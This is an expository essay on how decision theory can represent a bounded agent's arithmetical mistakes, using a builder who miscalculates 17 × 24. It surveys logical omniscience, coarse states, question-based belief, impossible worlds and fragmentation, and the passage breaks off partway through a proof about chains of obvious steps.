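# How to represent a bounded agent's logically or arithmetically false beliefs in decision theory

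## Why standard decision models have no room for an arithmetical mistake

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists mostly use versions of one model, in which the agent has degrees of belief, assigns a value to each outcome, and picks the option with the highest value on average. The model suits gamblers and insurers well because they are uncertain about how the dice or the weather will turn out. Every person and every computer is also a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and skill for working things out. The model suits bounded agents less well because they sometimes make arithmetical mistakes.

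A builder has to tile a floor 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long. She multiplies in her head and gets 398, but the correct answer is 408. Her supplier sells 400 tiles for $400 or 410 tiles for $410, and if she runs short, an extra delivery will cost her another $50. She knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, so she is 90% confident that the floor needs 398 tiles and 10% confident that it needs 408, and she orders 400.

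Anyone can understand this mistake. The standard model cannot describe it, and seeing why takes a few definitions.

### States, acts and credences

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954), he defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out no relevant aspect, and treated an act, or option, as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten", and breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet in the first state and no omelet in the second.

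A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's credences in the states add up to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by those credences:

EU(act) = the sum, over all states s, of Cr(s) × u(act(s))

Here Cr(s) is the credence in state s and u is the value of the outcome. If the builder cares only about money, the act with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest expected cost. Her problem then seems to fit in a small table.

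| | Floor needs 398 tiles (credence 0.9) | Floor needs 408 tiles (credence 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 | $400 | $450 | $405 |
| Order 410 | $410 | $410 | $410 |

The smaller order costs 0.9 × $400 + 0.1 × $450 = $405 on average, which is less than $410, so she places it, but she will actually pay $450.

The table gives the right prediction and looks like ordinary decision theory, but its first column describes a floor of 17 by 24 tiles that needs 398 tiles, which is impossible.

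### Why every state has to contain 408

Barton Lipman, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), traces the problem to the usual definition of a state as a complete and consistent description of a way the world might be. The consistency requirement rules out any state in which the agent's mistaken arithmetic is correct.

Suppose the builder has measured the room and has no doubt about its dimensions. Then the floor is 17 by 24 in every state to which she gives any credence. Each state is complete, so it settles how many tiles the floor needs. Each state is also consistent, so that number must be 408, as the dimensions imply. Her credence in 408 is therefore 1, and her credence in 398 is 0. Ordering 400 tiles is then certain to cost $450 and ordering 410 is certain to cost $410, so the model predicts that she orders 410.

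Adjusting her credences does not help, because 400 tiles are not enough in any remaining state. The smaller order therefore costs $450 whatever her credences are. The model can produce the order she places only if we change her values, for instance by supposing that she enjoys overpaying by $40.

Lipman's own example has the same structure. Someone can take either $100 or a box. He reads on a blackboard that the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and that otherwise it contains $200. Suppose the digit is not 1. Then the box holds $200 in every consistent state, so the model treats the box as the same act as a sure $200 and leaves out the uncertainty anyone would feel about the digit.

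Philosophers call the underlying assumption logical omniscience: the agent believes every logical and mathematical consequence of what she believes. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* derives it for models in which an agent knows something exactly when it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Such an agent knows every tautology, and if she knows p and knows that p implies q, she also knows q. Savage was aware that his theory has this feature, and remarked in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions". The proposition that 17 × 24 = 408 is decidable, so such a person cannot be uncertain about it.

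### Missing facts, unfinished sums and wrong answers

Savage considered the complaint that a person may not know what an act leads to. A cook, for example, might not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage's reply was to use more states, in this case four, one for each combination of the egg being good or rotten and a rotten egg spoiling the omelet or not. He thought it obvious that this repair works in general, and it does work for ignorance of facts about the world. If the builder were unsure whether the room was 24 or 25 tiles long, the modeller would add a state in which it was 25 long and needed 425 tiles.

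Suppose instead that the builder multiplies correctly but believes with credence 0.9 that ten sound tiles from an earlier job are still in her shed. She then has credence 0.9 that she needs to buy 398 tiles and 0.1 that she needs to buy 408, which gives the same numbers as the original table. The standard model can handle this new table because both columns describe situations that could be real, and she can find out which one she is in by opening the shed. The original table doesn't fit the model, despite having the same numbers, because its first column describes something that could not happen.

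Being uncertain about a calculation is different from getting it wrong. Before she multiplies, the builder may not know whether the product is above 400. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a purer example. One option pays the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. If no feasible method predicts the digit better than a coin toss, it seems rational to value the first option at 0.5 and take the 0.6. An agent who does so has made no mistake, because her choice takes into account that she can't compute the digit. This is usually called logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

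The builder's condition is worse than having an unfinished calculation, because she has done the sum and is confident in a wrong answer. Much of the literature is about unfinished calculations, and a theory of sensible odds for those does not by itself explain why anyone would assign probability 0.9 to the answer 398. Both problems, however, require states, or something that plays the same role, in which a mathematical falsehood holds.

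Her other beliefs add to the problem because they imply that the product is 408. If asked, she would agree that 24 rows are 20 rows plus 4 rows, that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that 340 + 68 = 408. No possible world fits all of these beliefs together with a product of 398, so the set of worlds that fits everything she believes is empty.

The model still fails if we allow her a little doubt about each step. Suppose she gives each of the three sums a credence of 0.99 and takes the splitting of the rows for granted. By the ordinary rules of probability, the probability that at least one sum is wrong is then at most 0.03, so her credence in 408 should be at least 0.97, but it is 0.1.

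### Could the mistake be about words?

A defender of the standard model can reply that the builder is perhaps wrong about which number the expression "17 × 24" picks out, rather than about arithmetic. That is an ordinary fact about language, which possible worlds can represent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this reply for some cases. A man walking around in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Schwarz explains in *Logical omniscience* that the man knows how warm it is but doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

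But the move doesn't cover every case. Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. No step in the explanation told her anything new, even about words. She already knew everything it relied on but had not put it together. He calls this a problem of access, not ignorance. The builder seems to be in the same position. She understands the numerals and the multiplication sign, and anyone who took her through the partial products, 340 and 68, would be reminding her of things she already accepts.

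The reinterpretation also does not, by itself, make the smaller order sensible. It can supply a column in which "17 × 24" names 398, but the number of tiles the floor needs does not depend on what an expression names. The modeller also has to assume some link between the agent's confusion about the expression and the number of tiles needed.

### Savage's challenge

Savage gave an example of the problem in a draft of his 1967 article "Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes. A person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but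 unable to demonstrate".

An agent in the standard model is certain of the digit from the start, so computing it is worth nothing to her. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) illustrates this with a story about Dr Watson. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson answers a hard logic problem within seconds, and Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note, though doing so takes a tiny bit of effort. But if he assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, the note gives him no new information, so looking only wastes effort and maximizing expected utility forbids it. By the same reasoning, the builder should not make even the slight effort of using a calculator that is lying on the counter.

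### Hintikka's dilemma

The logician Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the possible-worlds treatment of knowledge, arrived at the same difficulty from the side of logic. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out Hintikka's 1975 version as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows something exactly when it is true in every world that is possible as far as she knows.
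2. Some agents know one thing without knowing another thing that it logically implies.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible as far as the agent knows is logically possible.

Suppose an agent knows A, and let B be anything that A implies. By the first claim, A is true in all the worlds she has not ruled out. By the fourth, those worlds are all logically possible, and B is true in every logically possible world where A is true. So B is true in all the worlds she has not ruled out, and she therefore knows B, which contradicts the second claim.

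Hintikka had earlier defended omniscience as a kind of standard. He held that someone who knows the premises and denies knowing the conclusion is open to criticism, because an argument she would accept could change her mind. Jago finds this circular. Some agents would not accept the argument, or could not even read it, and once Hintikka's defence allows for them, "open to criticism" means only that a proof exists. Even if the builder is open to criticism, she still orders the same number of tiles. By 1975 Hintikka had decided to keep the second claim and drop the fourth.

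Lipman carried the choice over to decision theory. Either the agent believes all the consequences of her beliefs, or some of the states are inconsistent. A modeller who takes the first option cannot account for the order of 400 tiles. For the second, Lipman asks what justifies putting an inconsistent state into a model at all. One can describe a coherent day without rain even if it rains today, but nobody can describe coherent circumstances in which multiplication works as usual and 200 times 1 is not 200.

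### What the model is for

The best way to represent a logically or arithmetically false belief depends partly on the model's purpose. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of avoiding omniscience in logics of knowledge and conclude that the best one depends on the application. In decision theory, a modeller might have at least three aims: to predict a choice, to judge it, or to design an agent that makes its own choices.

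The tile supplier has to decide how many packs of 400 to keep in stock, so he needs a model that predicts the builder will order 400. The standard model does not predict this. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives a starker example. Someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and it follows from simple facts you are confident of that this answer is correct. The standard model therefore predicts that you will win the money.

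The order is harder to judge because there are two standards to judge it by. The builder chose well given her credences, since $405 is less than $410, but badly, by $40, given the actual floor. Savage mostly wanted to judge decisions, and he wanted his postulates in order to "police my own decisions for consistency". An ideal that nobody meets can still serve that purpose, as the rules of arithmetic do for people who make slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes such a standard from advice by pointing out that the same axioms define correct addition for children and adults, but a good teacher will not teach both groups the same way. "Believe that it is 408" is a correct standard for the builder but useless as advice, whereas she could follow the advice "Check it by doing 17 × 20 first".

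A designer has to specify what a machine with limited computing time will do, but for the bet on pi, the standard theory's only instruction is to calculate the digit. Omniscience can even rule out an optimal choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which one option pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's own program picks the sure 1/2 and 0 if it does not. If the program knows all the logical facts, including facts about itself, then when it picks the sure option it knows that the other would have paid more, and when it picks the other it knows that it will get nothing. They argue that no theory could give the best way to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. Their replacement theory requires only that the agent learn to choose well over an endless series of decisions, so it puts no constraint on a single order of tiles.

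### Five tests for a representation

Whatever the job, there are five things to ask of any proposed way of representing the builder.

1. It allows the mistake. She can have a credence of 0.9 in 398 while the floor is 17 by 24.
2. It excludes mistakes she would not make. Elga and Rayo consider the easy fix of dropping the rules of probability altogether, and object that "not just anything goes". Someone who understands the word "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. The builder, likewise, would never think that 24 rows need fewer tiles than 20 rows.
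3. It yields a choice. Much of the work on omniscience concerns all-or-nothing knowledge, and its output is a list of sentences that the agent knows or believes. A list with "17 × 24 = 398" on it leaves open whether she would pay $10 for ten spare tiles, which depends on how sure she is.
4. It gives an account of what calculating changes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, restate Savage's challenge as the problem of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn from mere thinking or computing. When the builder works through 340 and 68, something in the model has to move.
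5. Observers can check it against behaviour. Schwarz points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, and that the evidence against omniscience consists of things like a customer who miscounts his change and complains to the cashier.

The last test is hard to pass. The builder will expect the smaller order to be cheaper whenever her credence in 408 is below 0.2, so a single order of 400 tiles cannot show that her credence is 0.1. Varying the prices gives a closer estimate, because at 0.1 she should switch to the larger order once the charge for running short goes above $100. But a builder who multiplies correctly and is counting on ten tiles in the shed would switch at the same point. To tell them apart, an observer would have to offer each of them a calculator and see who uses it.

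The first two tests are also in tension, as Elga and Rayo prove. A credence function respects an implication when it gives the conclusion at least as much credence as the premise. If each sentence in a chain obviously implies the next, a credence function that respects every step must give the last sentence at least as much credence as the first, however unobvious the connection between those two may be. Such a chain runs from the dimensions of the floor to the number 408. If the builder's credence is near 1 at the start and 0.1 at the end, it drops at some step that she would call obvious. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the whole problem as one of balance between how far a model idealizes its agents and what logic those agents can manage. Modellers have looked for that balance by describing the situation in coarser states, giving one agent several coherent belief states,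 adding impossible worlds in which the mistake is true, and using a parameter to stand for one known mistake.

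## Describing the situation in coarser states

The simplest repair is to leave the width, the length and their product out of the states. The builder's order depends on whether 400 tiles will cover the floor, so a modeller can use just two states, "400 is enough" and "400 is not enough".

| | 400 is enough (credence 0.9) | 400 is not enough (credence 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 400 | $400 | $450 | $405 |
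| Order 410 | $410 | $410 | $410 |

Her credences over these two states obey the probability axioms, and the model correctly predicts that she orders 400 tiles. Neither state is contradictory, since 400 tiles are enough for many floors. "400 is enough" is impossible only given that this floor is 17 by 24, and the table omits those dimensions.

Savage expected modellers to simplify. He called a description that includes everything relevant the grand world, and a simplified description made for one decision a small world. Each state of a small world lumps together many states of the grand world. *Making decisions in large worlds*, a paper by the economist Ken Binmore, explains the idea through two proverbs that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. Savage built his theory for small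 worlds and thought it "preposterous" to treat every world as small.

The tile table is not quite a small world in Savage's sense, though. "400 is enough" would have to stand for a set of grand-world states, and the obvious candidates are worlds with a smaller floor, such as 16 by 24, which needs 384 tiles. The builder has already ruled those out by measuring. If the grand world includes her measurements, the set is empty and her credence in it should be 0. So the table works only if we keep it separate from her other beliefs.

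### Where two states run out

Suppose the builder also considers laying the floor in two stages, with a separate delivery for each. She works out that the first 20 rows need 340 tiles and the last 4 rows need 68, and she would order those amounts. To put both decisions into one model, the modeller needs states that specify whether the first stage needs 340 tiles, whether the second needs 68, and whether 400 are enough for the whole floor. In one of the eight possible combinations, the stages need 340 and 68 tiles, yet 400 are enough for the whole floor.

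If the modeller keeps that combination, the model contains an impossible state, which the repair was meant to avoid. If he removes it, a builder who is sure of 340 and 68 must give zero credence to "400 is enough", and the model again predicts that she orders 410.

Coarser states also make learning hard to model. Suppose her apprentice remarks that 17 × 20 = 340. In the standard model, an agent learns by discarding the states that the new information rules out and scaling up her credences in the rest. The apprentice's remark rules out neither "400 is enough" nor "400 is not enough", so her credence stays at 0.9. In real life the remark might well lead her to add 68 and phone the supplier. The modeller can lower her credence by hand, but the model doesn't determine when to do so or by how much.

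The table also fits the builder who is counting on ten spare tiles in her shed. The apprentice's remark should matter to only one of these women, but the two-state model gives them identical beliefs. The model is adequate for a supplier who only wants to know how many packs of 400 to stock, but not for anyone who wants to know what the builder will do next.

### Stalnaker's reply: a mistake about an expression

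Robert Stalnaker keeps full possible worlds and changes what the mistaken belief is about. On his view, when we say that someone believes a mathematical falsehood, we are sometimes reporting a belief about language, for instance that a certain sentence is true. Soysal defends a version of this view in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, where mathematical beliefs are about the relations between sentences and what they express. The builder then assigns credence 0.9 to the possible worlds in which "17 × 24" names 398.

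Explaining her order is harder, because the modeller still has to link the expression to the floor. Suppose he adds a belief that "17 × 24" names the number of tiles needed. She then believes that the floor is 17 by 24, that the expression names the number of tiles it needs, and that the expression names 398. No possible world fits all three beliefs, because a floor of that size needs 408 tiles. A defender could reply that she is also confused about what the "24" on her tape measure names. But 398 is not a multiple of 17, so no whole number of 17-tile rows would give it, and she would have to be confused about another numeral too. That seems a lot of linguistic confusion to attribute to someone who made a multiplication error.

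Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, raises another objection, using a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's argument about translation. A German builder could make the English builder's mistake without having any beliefs about the English words "seventeen times twenty-four". If the English builder's belief is about those words, the two builders believe different things, although they seem to have made the same mistake. Nuffer argues that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid the objection fails, and that the problem affects any account that treats informative necessary truths as truths about language.

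*Idle Questions* (Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal) adds that the strategy gives people odd combinations of beliefs. Someone who understands the sentence "the floor needs 408 tiles" would believe that the floor needs 408 tiles without believing that the sentence is true. The strategy also makes people's choices depend on whether sentences are true, when they usually care about something else, as the builder cares about covering a floor.

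The objection Soysal considers most pressing is that omniscience returns for beliefs about which sentences are true. The builder accepts the sentences that state the partial products and their total, and the rules for combining them. In every world where those sentences are true and the rules preserve truth, "17 × 24 = 408" is also true. So if she believes whatever follows from her beliefs, she believes that this sentence is true. Stalnaker answers by dividing her beliefs among separate belief states. Soysal instead adds a computational model of belief to the account of what mathematical beliefs are about.

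Many theorists have concluded that a set of worlds is too coarse to describe what someone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics* lists among their reasons that logically equivalent claims appear to differ. One way to add structure, without representing beliefs as sentences, is to record which question a belief answers.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

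The two-state table correctly represents the builder as not thinking about everything at once. When she places her order, she is asking herself how many tiles she needs. The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have each developed a theory of belief around this idea.

In these theories, a question is a partition of the possible worlds into cells that don't overlap, and each cell is a complete answer. "How many tiles does the floor need?" puts the worlds where it needs 398 into one cell, the worlds where it needs 399 into another, and so on. A partial answer, such as "more than 400", is a set of cells. For Hoek, the content of a belief is a question and an answer to it, so two beliefs can be true in exactly the same worlds and still differ.

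*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* contains Hoek's argument for including the question. Suppose that anyone who believes "A and B" believes B, and that what someone believes depends only on the worlds in which it is true. Let A imply B. Then "A" and "A and B" are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes A also believes "A and B", and therefore B. So two assumptions that look harmless imply that anyone who believes A believes everything A implies. Hoek gives up the assumption that only the worlds matter. Yalcin keeps sets of worlds as the contents of beliefs, but he lets someone believe "A and B" in answer to a large question without believing A in answer to a smaller one.

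Nobody can ask every question, because drawing distinctions uses memory. Yalcin measures the memory a question requires as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it divides the possibilities into, rounded up, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal report in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. Distinguishing 1,000 possible numbers of tiles takes 10 bits, while asking whether 400 are enough takes one.

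### From questions to choices

Stalnaker considered question-based belief in 1991 and set it aside. He could see how it would work for "expert systems and people who staff information booths", but not how answers to questions would guide everything else that people do. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) tries to explain how such answers guide action.

On the usual view, someone who believes p avoids any option that is worse than some alternative in every world where p is true. Hoek shows that this principle is enough to bring back omniscience. Suppose p implies q, and one option is worse than another in every world where q is true. Since q is true in every world where p is true, the option is worse in all of those worlds too. Someone who acts on p therefore acts as if she believed q. Removing "the floor needs 408 tiles" from the builder's beliefs would not change her order, because her belief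 about the dimensions would still make her buy 410.

Hoek's replacement principle links each belief to a kind of choice. He treats an option as a function from worlds to payoffs. A choice *raises* a question if each option has the same payoff throughout each cell of that question, so a complete answer would settle every option's payoff. In an ordinary decision table, the columns are the cells of a question that the choice raises. The principle covers only choices that raise a given question Q. In those choices, a person who believes A in answer to Q avoids any option that is worse than another throughout A.

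In one of his examples, based on a case from Elga and Rayo, a sphinx pins Tom to the ground and offers to make him rich if he can name an English word ending in -MT. Tom gives up. That night he writes home that he never dreamt sphinxes were real, and then notices that "dreamt" ends in -MT.

The usual view has trouble explaining Tom's choices. He spells "dreamt" correctly in his letter, so he must believe that it ends in -MT. But in every world where it does, "dreamt" is a better reply to the sphinx than "I don't know", so he should have given it. On Hoek's account, the two choices have different columns. For the letter, the columns are the possible spellings of "dreamt", and Tom has a view about those. For the sphinx, they are the possible lists of English words ending in -MT. The spelling of "dreamt" does not settle whether "prompt" would have been a winning reply, so the riddle raises a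 different question from the one Tom can answer.

### Which consequences come free

Hoek restricts which combinations of answers a person can believe. He calls one question part of another if every complete answer to the larger one settles the smaller one. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?" If you believe that it is 5 July in answer to the question about the date, you must also believe that it is July. Conversely, if you have a view about the date and are sure that the month is July, your view about the date must exclude every other month. Hoek also rules out believing an outright contradiction.

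These rules follow from Hoek's link between belief and choice, plus the assumption that someone who is disposed to act on a belief, because of what she believes, has that belief. Any choice that raises a small question also raises every larger question that contains it, so the person's views on the two must support the same option. Views on questions that merely overlap must agree on the overlap. Someone with opinions about the capitals of Europe and the capitals of Asia must give Turkey the same capital both times. Hoek describes the result as a web, in which a change of mind about one question can spread to distant ones through the questions in between.

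Drawing consequences that these rules don't cover takes effort. Hoek cites an experiment in which one group of University of Arizona students estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median answers were 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan, which contains Detroit. In his own version, one student, Mandy, guesses that Michigan had around 150 murders. When someone mentions Detroit, she says that the city alone had over 200, so the number for Michigan must be much higher.

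Mandy knew all along that Detroit had more than 200 murders. But the number of murders in Detroit does not determine the number in Michigan, or vice versa, so neither question is part of the other. She corrects herself by asking both questions together. Each cell of the combined question is a pair of numbers, and no cell has fewer murders in Michigan than in Detroit, because no possible world does. Her belief about Detroit rules out every pair in which Detroit had 200 or fewer, and in all the remaining pairs Michigan had more than 200. She has learned no new fact about the world, but she will now answer differently when asked about Michigan.

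So deduction, for Hoek, is largely a matter of asking new questions, which he uses to explain why it can be hard. Sometimes a person lacks a concept the question requires. In Stalnaker's example, King William III believed that England could avoid war with France, but he could not have asked whether it could avoid *nuclear* war. Sometimes the question is too big to keep in mind, and sometimes the person doesn't think of the right one. Hoek illustrates this last difficulty with a puzzle in which unmarried Jack looks at Kate, who looks at married George, and people have to say whether an unmarried person is looking at a married one. In one survey, 86% replied that the information did not settle it. It does, as you can see by asking whether Kate is married. If she is, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George.

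### The tile order as a web of questions

This theory can represent the builder, at least at first. She believes that the floor is 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long, and that it probably needs 398 tiles. Each belief answers a separate question, and neither the width alone nor the length alone settles the number of tiles. The cell for 398 tiles contains worlds where the floor is 2 by 199, so it is not empty. She can therefore have a credence of 0.9 in that cell while her measurements remain part of the model, which the two-state table could not do.

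Hoek mostly discusses all-or-nothing belief, but he suggests that credences could be relative to questions too. Under some assumptions, someone who never accepts a combination of bets about a question that is sure to lose can be described as maximizing expected utility with definite credences about that question. In the tile order, the question is how many tiles the floor needs, and credences of 0.9 and 0.1 about it lead her to order 400.

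Multiplying then amounts to asking for the width and length together. Each complete answer fixes the number of tiles, so "17 by 24" leaves only 408. Her case is harder than that of someone with no view, because she has to give up a belief as well as gain one. Hoek's rule for adding beliefs does not cover giving one up, and he leaves belief revision for further work.

Suppose that before ordering the tiles she buys a sheet of underlay cut to fit the floor. That choice raises the question of width and length together, and she answers it without hesitation by asking for 17 by 24. The number of tiles is part of that question, so she must already believe it is 408, and the theory predicts that she orders 410. Her mistake fits the theory only if she never thinks of the width and length together, which is hard to believe of someone who has just bought the underlay.

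### Omniscience comes back

Kipper and colleagues illustrate this objection with Chip, who knows by heart that his debit card's security code is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so Hoek's rules require Chip to believe that it is prime, that it is the 28th prime, and whatever else follows from its being 107. Chip understands what a prime is and may even be wondering whether 107 is one, so a missing concept or a lapse of attention can't explain his ignorance. If Hoek replied that Chip doesn't really believe that the code is 107, the same standard would imply that people have hardly any beliefs.

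They also argue that one of Hoek's own examples counts against his view. Juliet sees the digits 6300 at the end of a smudged phone number and recognises it as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. Hoek explains this by saying that she faces different questions at home and in the booth. But "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of "What is Romeo's number?" Since she has a partial answer to the larger question, Hoek's rules add the last four digits to it, and she should be able to finish dialling.

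Another problem would remain even without the rules about parts. Hoek builds questions and answers out of possible worlds, so he cannot separate claims that are true in the same worlds. "107 is prime" comes out as the same proposition as "107 either is or isn't prime". The theory can therefore represent the builder's mistaken belief about her floor, but not a mistaken belief in pure arithmetic. "17 × 24 = 398" is true in no possible world, which makes it the same proposition as a contradiction, and Hoek's agents never believe contradictions. If the builder took a bet on the multiplication alone, the theory could not explain her choice by a belief that 17 × 24 = 398.

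Adding impossible worlds would separate these claims, but Kipper and colleagues argue that it would break the account of parts. In one such world it would be 5 July but not July, so the date would no longer determine the month. Dropping the rules about parts is no easier, because Hoek derives them from the link between belief and choice that was his answer to Stalnaker.

I find no obvious way around the first objection, given how directly it applies to the underlay.

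### A looser link between belief and action

Kipper and colleagues also think that Hoek ties belief to action too tightly. Juliet might know Romeo's number when a friend asks for it but not when she has to dial it, or she might forget it when she panics or when loud music is playing, even though the question could be the same each time. Hoek wants a firm link because people explain behaviour by citing beliefs. Mary's belief that eating beans every day keeps her healthy explains why she eats them every day, and it would explain much less if beliefs guided people only now and then. Kipper and colleagues reply that dispositions are useful for prediction although they depend on normal conditions. For example, a match is disposed to light when struck, but it needs oxygen to light.

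They therefore propose that belief depends on circumstances in general, including the question. In their formal version, each sentence comes with a set of normal circumstances. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a set of options and a time limit and returns a choice, or "do nothing" if it runs out of time. An agent believes the sentence if, in all of its normal circumstances, her algorithm avoids options that are never better and sometimes worse than an alternative, given the information that goes with the sentence.

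This handles the builder's case quite easily. The normal circumstances for "the floor is 17 by 24" might include buying underlay, when she reads the numbers off her notes and gets them right. The normal circumstances for "the floor needs 408 tiles" would include ordering tiles, when she multiplies in her head and orders the wrong number. So she believes the first sentence but not the second, although the dimensions imply the number of tiles.

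Time limits also explain a kind of ignorance that Yalcin's memory requirements don't. Storing whether a chess position contains a forced checkmate takes one bit, while storing the position itself takes about 133 bits. A competent player can see the position at a glance but may not know whether it contains a forced checkmate, because working that out would take too long.

Like Hoek's rules, the algorithms connect some of an agent's beliefs to one another. To check whether 294 is divisible by 6, most people first check whether it is divisible by 2, so someone who believes that it is divisible by 6 will usually believe that it is even. Someone who had memorized the multiples of 6 could skip that check and might not believe that 294 is even.

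This flexibility requires the modeller to supply the circumstances and the algorithm. If he chooses them after watching the builder order 400 tiles, the model will fit her order but will not have predicted it. Pure arithmetic is also a problem. Options cannot be compared across worlds where 17 × 24 = 398, because there are no such worlds, so Kipper and colleagues suggest that the relevant information might be that the sentence is true, which is Stalnaker's idea. Their definition also does not allow for degrees of belief, although the builder's order depends on how confident she is. They describe the general proposal as tentative.

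### Coarse degrees of belief

So far the coarseness has been in what the builder has beliefs about. A model can also be coarse about how strongly she believes things, using a few words such as "likely" and "certain" instead of every number from 0 to 1. The two are easy to confuse because both make an agent simpler, but only coarseness in what she has beliefs about allows for an arithmetical mistake.

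*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives a general way of building such models. The modeller picks a language and defines a *situation* as a largest set of its sentences that can all be true together. Utilities attach to situations, so an agent can prefer one outcome to another only if the language can describe the difference. In the opening example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. A language with two levels of belief, in which Alice either expects the proposal or doesn't, is enough to describe what he wants, and the modeller can add a few more levels if needed. A language can also describe prices coarsely. A shopper whose language has one term for prices from $290 up to $300 and another for those from $300 up to $310 will care about the difference between $299 and $300 but not between $300 and $301.

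Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, apply this to probabilities. In their illustration an agent replaces each probability with a word and then calculates with one number for each word:

| Probability | Word | Number used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain | 1 |
| 0.95 to just under 1 | near certain | 0.975 |
| 0.85 to just under 0.95 | likely | 0.9 |
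| above 0.05, up to 0.15 | unlikely | 0.1 |
| above 0, up to 0.05 | slight chance | 0.025 |
| 0 | no chance | 0 |

Describing probabilities in words can explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.1 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 0.1 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be −10, 1 and 3. With exact probabilities, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.09, which is higher than the sure million's utility of 1. If the agent instead treats the 0.01 chance of nothing as a "slight chance", which counts as 0.025, and 0.89 as 0.9, the gamble is worth only 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.95, so she takes the sure million. In the second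 pair, she regards both 0.11 and 0.1 as "unlikely", so she chooses the larger prize. The numbers she uses for the first gamble add up to 1.025, so they are not strictly probabilities.

This vocabulary changes nothing for the builder, because her credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are "likely" and "unlikely", which count as 0.9 and 0.1. But suppose her credence in 408 were 0.14 and running short cost $90. With exact numbers, the smaller order has an expected cost of $412.60, so she should order 410. If 0.14 is "unlikely" and therefore counts as 0.1, the expected cost is $409 and she orders 400.

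But her credence in 398 still needs an explanation. If the language can describe the floor's dimensions and its sentences obey arithmetic, a builder who is "certain" of her measurements is also "certain" of 408, however few words she has for likelihood.

The modeller can avoid this by leaving out the arithmetic that connects the sentences. Bjorndahl and colleagues do something similar, apparently for convenience, in an example about a library book. Alice can return the book today, and a separate sentence represents her returning it tomorrow. Their model allows both to be true, although she can't return the same book twice, and they note that a modeller could easily add a rule against it. Similarly, a modeller could treat "the floor is 17 by 24" and "400 is enough" as unrelated sentences, so that the builder could believe both. But the builder could then also believe that the floor is 17 by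 24 and that 5 tiles are enough, unless the modeller added a rule against that specific mistake.

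## Giving one agent several coherent belief states

A modeller cannot list and forbid every silly mistake, so a general rule would be better. Under one attractive rule, the builder may be wrong about hard questions but must respect every obvious step. For example, she could get the product wrong, but she could not think that 340 + 68 is 500. Elga and Rayo show that an agent with a single credence function cannot follow this rule and still make the builder's mistake.

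### A chain of obvious steps

Consider five sentences about the floor.

- A1: The floor is 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long.
- A2: The floor needs 17 × 24 tiles.
- A3: The floor needs (17 × 20) + (17 × 4) tiles.
- A4: The floor needs 340 + 68 tiles.
- A5: The floor needs 408 tiles.

Most people who can multiply would find each step obvious. Let q be a credence function that respects every step, so that it never gives a sentence less credence than the one before. Then q must give A5 at least as much credence as A1, and the proof takes two lines:

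1. Since q respects every step, q(A1) ≤ q(A2) ≤ q(A3) ≤ q(A4) ≤ q(A5).
2. Therefore q(A1) ≤ q(A5).

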